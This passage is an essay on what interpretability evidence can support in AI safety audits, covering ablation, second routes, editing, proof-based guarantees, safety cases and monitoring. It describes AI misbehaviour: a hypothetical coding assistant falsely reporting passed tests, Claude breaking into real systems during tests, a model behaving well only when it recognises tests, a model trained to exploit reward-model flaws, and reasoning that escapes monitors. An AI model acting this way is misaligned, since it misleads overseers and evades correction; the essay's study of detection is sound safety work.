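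To know that removing c is enough, the auditor must also know that there is no third route, for example through f and g. The experiments that showed a, b and c to be parts could have come out the same whether or not that route existed. Matched interlevel experiments can confirm parts but never exclude anything, so they can't support either of the last two claims. Confirming more parts doesn't help unless the auditor can also show that the list is complete.

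Barez, Wu and colleagues make a related distinction in a survey that the University of Oxford announced in November 2026. Two of their five criteria for judging an explanation are how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour and how completely it explains that behaviour. Claims about contribution and prediction need an accurate explanation, while claims about removal and exclusivity need one that is also complete.

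The analyst's choices threaten claims about removal more than claims about contribution. Two auditors who set different thresholds will disagree about which edges belong to a circuit, but they can agree about the effect of every edge, so claims about contribution still hold as long as each auditor states the units, prompts and ablation method. Claims about removal can fail because edges that each fall below the threshold might produce the behaviour together, and because an auditor who picks one circuit among several leaves the others active.

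### An auditor and a second route

In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant sometimes tells its user that all tests passed when some failed. An auditor writes 1,000 prompts in which the user pastes a log of failed tests into the conversation, and the model gives a false report on 400 of them. The auditor finds a circuit of 50 components and ablates it, and the false reports stop.

Unknown to the auditor, the model uses different components when it reads the log from a file.

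| False reports per 1,000 prompts | Log pasted into the conversation | Log in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 400 | 300 |
| Circuit ablated | 0 | 280 |
| 50 random components ablated | 390 | 290 |

The auditor has seen only the middle column. The last row is a control like one Li and Subramani use, with random components that match the circuit in number and type. Without it, the auditor could not rule out that any damage of that size would have stopped the behaviour.

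The auditor may report that ablating these 50 components reduced false reports from 400 to 0 on 1,000 prompts of a stated kind, while ablating random components barely changed the number. The auditor can also say with 95% confidence that the false-report rate after the ablation is below about 0.3% on prompts drawn the same way. At that rate, an assistant handling a million such requests a day could still give up to about 3,000 false reports daily. The auditor may not report that the model has lost its mechanism for false reports, because the test covered only one kind of prompt.

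Further tests would make a stronger report possible.

The auditor can test **transfer to new inputs** by varying whatever the circuit might depend on, such as where the log appears, how long it is and who asked for it. In this case, the test exposes the second route immediately. It only reveals routes that the new prompts activate, so a route that needs a rare trigger would stay hidden.

**Searching for low-overlap alternatives.** The auditor repeats the circuit search with a penalty on the 50 components already found, as researchers did when they looked for a second IOI circuit in GPT-2. Any circuit this finds could be an artifact of the search, so the auditor ablates it in the model that has already lost the first one. If false reports about files then fall from 280 to nearly zero, the second circuit was a working route. A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would have found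 an existing route. The auditor can estimate its detection rate by training copies of the model with a known second route and running the search on them. Even then, the result covers only routes similar to the planted ones.

**Retesting after ablation.** Removing the circuit may activate backup components, so the auditor needs to search the ablated model from scratch. The auditor also needs to repeat the search after any further training, which could rebuild the behaviour from what remains.

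If these checks find only one extra route, the auditor can say that ablating both circuits stopped the behaviour on both kinds of prompt, and that a search with a known detection rate found no third route. This is evidence for the claim about removal, though limited by the prompts and the search. The auditor still cannot establish that nothing else produces the behaviour. That stronger claim matters mostly when someone wants to know whether the behaviour could come back, for instance after a customer fine-tunes the model.

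Anthropic met the same problem when searching transcripts instead of circuits. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The second negative result is much more convincing than the first because the search covered more transcripts and found all four known incidents again.

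### Does knowing where a mechanism is help to change it?

In the auditor's case, ablating the circuit at least worked on the original prompts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found almost no connection between how well researchers can locate a fact in a model and how well they can change it.

They located and edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of denoising. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923, and adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then restored the original values in a few layers at a time, and the layers that bring "Seattle" back are the ones that carry the fact. To change a fact, they used ROME, which makes a small, targeted change to one MLP layer so that the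 model gives a different answer.

Tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict how well an edit to that layer would work. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME, the editing method, averaged above 96% of the maximum score at every layer tested except the last.

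Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override what the others have accumulated. They conclude that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions, and that tracing may still correctly show where the information flows.

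Many researchers have supported claims about where a circuit is located by changing a component there and showing that the model's behaviour changes. If an edit works nearly anywhere, its success at the chosen place is poor evidence that the place is special. Ablation is less open to this objection because it only removes something, but an auditor should still ablate other places for comparison.

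The experiments are old and concern short factual statements in a model that is small by current standards. More recent results are mixed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks are an unpromising target too, since ablating one task's circuit usually harms other tasks about as much. But Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model. Knowing what a feature affects may be a better guide for intervention than knowing where something is stored.

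Another approach is to decide before training where a model will store certain knowledge. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a method that confines dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous applications) to particular modules, which developers can then switch on or off. Training creates the boundary, as it does in sparse models, so nobody has to discover it afterwards. Someone still has to test whether the rest of the model picked up some of the same knowledge, but the developers know which parts to remove, and the model was trained to keep the knowledge there.

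### Proofs that allow for ignorance

One way to make a claim about the whole network without first finding a complete boundary is to assume the worst about everything outside the part one understands. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call this pessimal ablation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The analyst sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values within limits that can be proved from the weights.

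An incomplete account of the model then weakens the guarantee without making it false. Suppose the part of a model that an analyst understands favours the right answer by 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 logits on four inputs. If the analyst can prove that the rest of the model shifts this margin by at most 0.8 logits, the model must be right on the first three inputs, so its accuracy is at least 75%. An analyst who understood less might only be able to prove a limit of 1.5, which guarantees 50%. Both guarantees are true, even though the model may be right on all four inputs. Two analysts who put the boundary in different places can also both prove true guarantees, though a badly placed boundary makes a guarantee less useful.

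Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers with a single attention head and no MLP blocks. They trained 151 models, each to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and average accuracy was 99.92%. The models work by giving larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and then copying whatever they attend to. The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees. Three of them show the pattern.

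| Proof | How it treats the model | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs it on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Splits it into three paths and checks a much smaller set of inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the account of how it finds and copies the largest number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because a model of this kind that gets all the relevant simple inputs right will also get the more complicated ones right. The proof therefore takes about one four-millionth of the computation that brute force does, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof takes even less computation but lowers the guarantee much more, because the account it relies on is only approximately true of the models. Among proofs of similar length, the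 guarantee tended to be tighter for models that fitted the account more closely.

The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on how an analyst combines the unexplained parts. When two terms depend on the same variable, a simple proof takes the worst case of each term separately, which may mean assuming that the variable has two different values at once. Gross and colleagues avoid part of this error by moving the variable's average effect from one term to the other. Without that step, the guarantee in the sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

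The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is that worst-case errors accumulate. If 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 0.01 with random signs, they will usually shift the total by about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 1. In the real models, approximating several matrices separately gave a limit on the combined error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. A typical ablation study would not reveal this problem. Zero-ablating the part of the attention that depends on position changed accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%, so most analysts would leave that part out of their explanation.

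*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general test for mechanistic explanations. A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns the best guarantee it can prove from them. A good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof. An explanation that leaves out something important gets a low score, even if no one knows what is missing. Two other papers, from 2024 and 2025, use the same approach.

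For the auditor of the coding assistant, such a proof would be better than any search for a second route, because it would cover routes nobody had thought of. It would also require formally defining a false report and the inputs to cover, which is much harder than defining the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of what is typical. This might make the method practical for larger models, but it would no longer provide a guarantee, and it could fail in the unusual cases that matter for safety.

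### What current safety cases rely on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to claiming that there is nothing else in the model. One step of its argument is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic gives four grounds for this, none of which is a claim to have mapped the models' circuits: experience with its earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them.

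Anthropic describes each ground alone as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each would miss a real problem one time in five. All four would miss it about once in 600 times if their failures were independent, but could all miss it as often as one time in five if they shared a blind spot. A model's ability to recognise tests might be such a blind spot for more than one of them, and the report lists this among its limitations.

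For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, like the false reports about logs in files, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This is a sensible way to deal with an incomplete search, because the argument doesn't depend on knowing every route.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe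 their review as relatively lightweight, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. If METR is right, the argument will weaken as models become more capable, unless evidence about the models themselves provides some of the support that limited capabilities provide now.

Interpretability has already helped with audits in more modest ways. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

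The result does not depend on drawing a circuit boundary. It shows that the signal contributes to good behaviour in tests, so the original 0% was misleading. The 8% is harder to interpret. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher, but adding or subtracting directions can also push a model into states it never normally enters. An auditor could safely report that the first test was unreliable and treat the 8% as a warning.

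A blind experiment gives further evidence that signals can be useful without a complete account. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a round-up of papers from March of that year, describes how researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the models that scored its answers. They invented 52 flaws and trained it to exploit 47 of them, and it exploited the other five too. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it. The two teams with sparse autoencoders quickly found features related to the flaws and used them to identify the hidden objective. They were looking for one planted problem, so their success doesn't show that the same tools could establish that a model has none.

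### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda and colleagues now choose problems that matter directly for safety and measure progress on proxy tasks, which have a clear score and stand in for the real goal. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. These scores improved, but the team could not learn from them what the features were good for. In a practical test, the team predicted that classifiers built from sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but the prediction mostly failed.

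In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that years of work towards near-complete understanding contributed nothing to the Sonnet 4.5 audit. He says the method that worked was subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main goal used to be to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Two of its priorities are monitoring models for misalignment that they don't express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

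Monitoring is needed because developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic's published document about the model's testing), which reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Investigations are needed because of incidents such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, where it matters how the model interpreted its situation.

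Both priorities fit the claims that don't need a boundary. A monitor needs a signal that predicts misbehaviour, and an investigation needs to show that some factor contributed to a particular action. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The original tool measures how activations affect later ones and averages this over many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, without requiring anyone to specify which components belong to the circuit for those steps.

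But silence from a monitor is weaker evidence than an alarm. If a monitor catches 90% of the cases researchers planted, they still don't know how well it detects kinds of misbehaviour they never thought to plant. Anthropic has built a benchmark of transcripts that exploit monitors' blind spots, which helps with the blind spots its researchers can imagine. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, adds that tools which describe activations in words can report thoughts the model never had. It also argues that researchers who judge interpretability only by practical scores will keep whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

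### The case for full understanding

Neither monitoring nor incident investigations can establish the claims about removal and exclusivity, which are the ones a developer would most like to make about deception or sabotage. That is one reason not to abandon the more ambitious programme, and Gao gives two others in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer. A debugger shows everything at once, including mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. A similarly complete view of a model would help most when competing explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as when a model is only pretending to be aligned. Gao also expects future models to be very different from current ones, and a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better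 chance of knowing when it will stop working.

Gao thinks progress is measurable. In the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for behaviours roughly as complex as IOI. The 2022 IOI circuit consisted of whole heads with 64 channels each. The test was also stricter, because it set everything outside the circuit to its average value over all the training text, not just over similar prompts. But Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest available tests, and that full understanding may be impossible.

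*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more general reason for optimism. Biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But according to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda once hoped for the ambitious version of interpretability and now sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

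A reply to Gao's essay points out that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a researcher has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere would change the answer. Good heuristic arguments might come close, but self-repair and components that work against the right answer make these hard in practice too. This is a convincing objection to claiming certainty, which no safety case has, but a weaker objection to narrowing the space where hidden structure could be. A network with most of its connections missing has fewer places for a second route, and any improvement in the limits that Gross and colleagues need would rule out more of those places.

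Another reader defends the ambitious programme on different grounds. Once developers use a signal to select or train their models, they also favour models that misbehave without producing the signal. A fuller understanding might stay useful for longer, and it would let developers correct the cause of misbehaviour instead of repeatedly suppressing the symptom. So laboratories that depend on monitors have a practical reason to keep some people working on the harder problem.

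A mathematician who commented on the essay asks whether researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of a model's inputs but none that covers them all. This is plausible because different kinds of prompt can involve different circuits. An auditor could then have a correct explanation for every region studied so far and still not know which one applied to an unfamiliar request.
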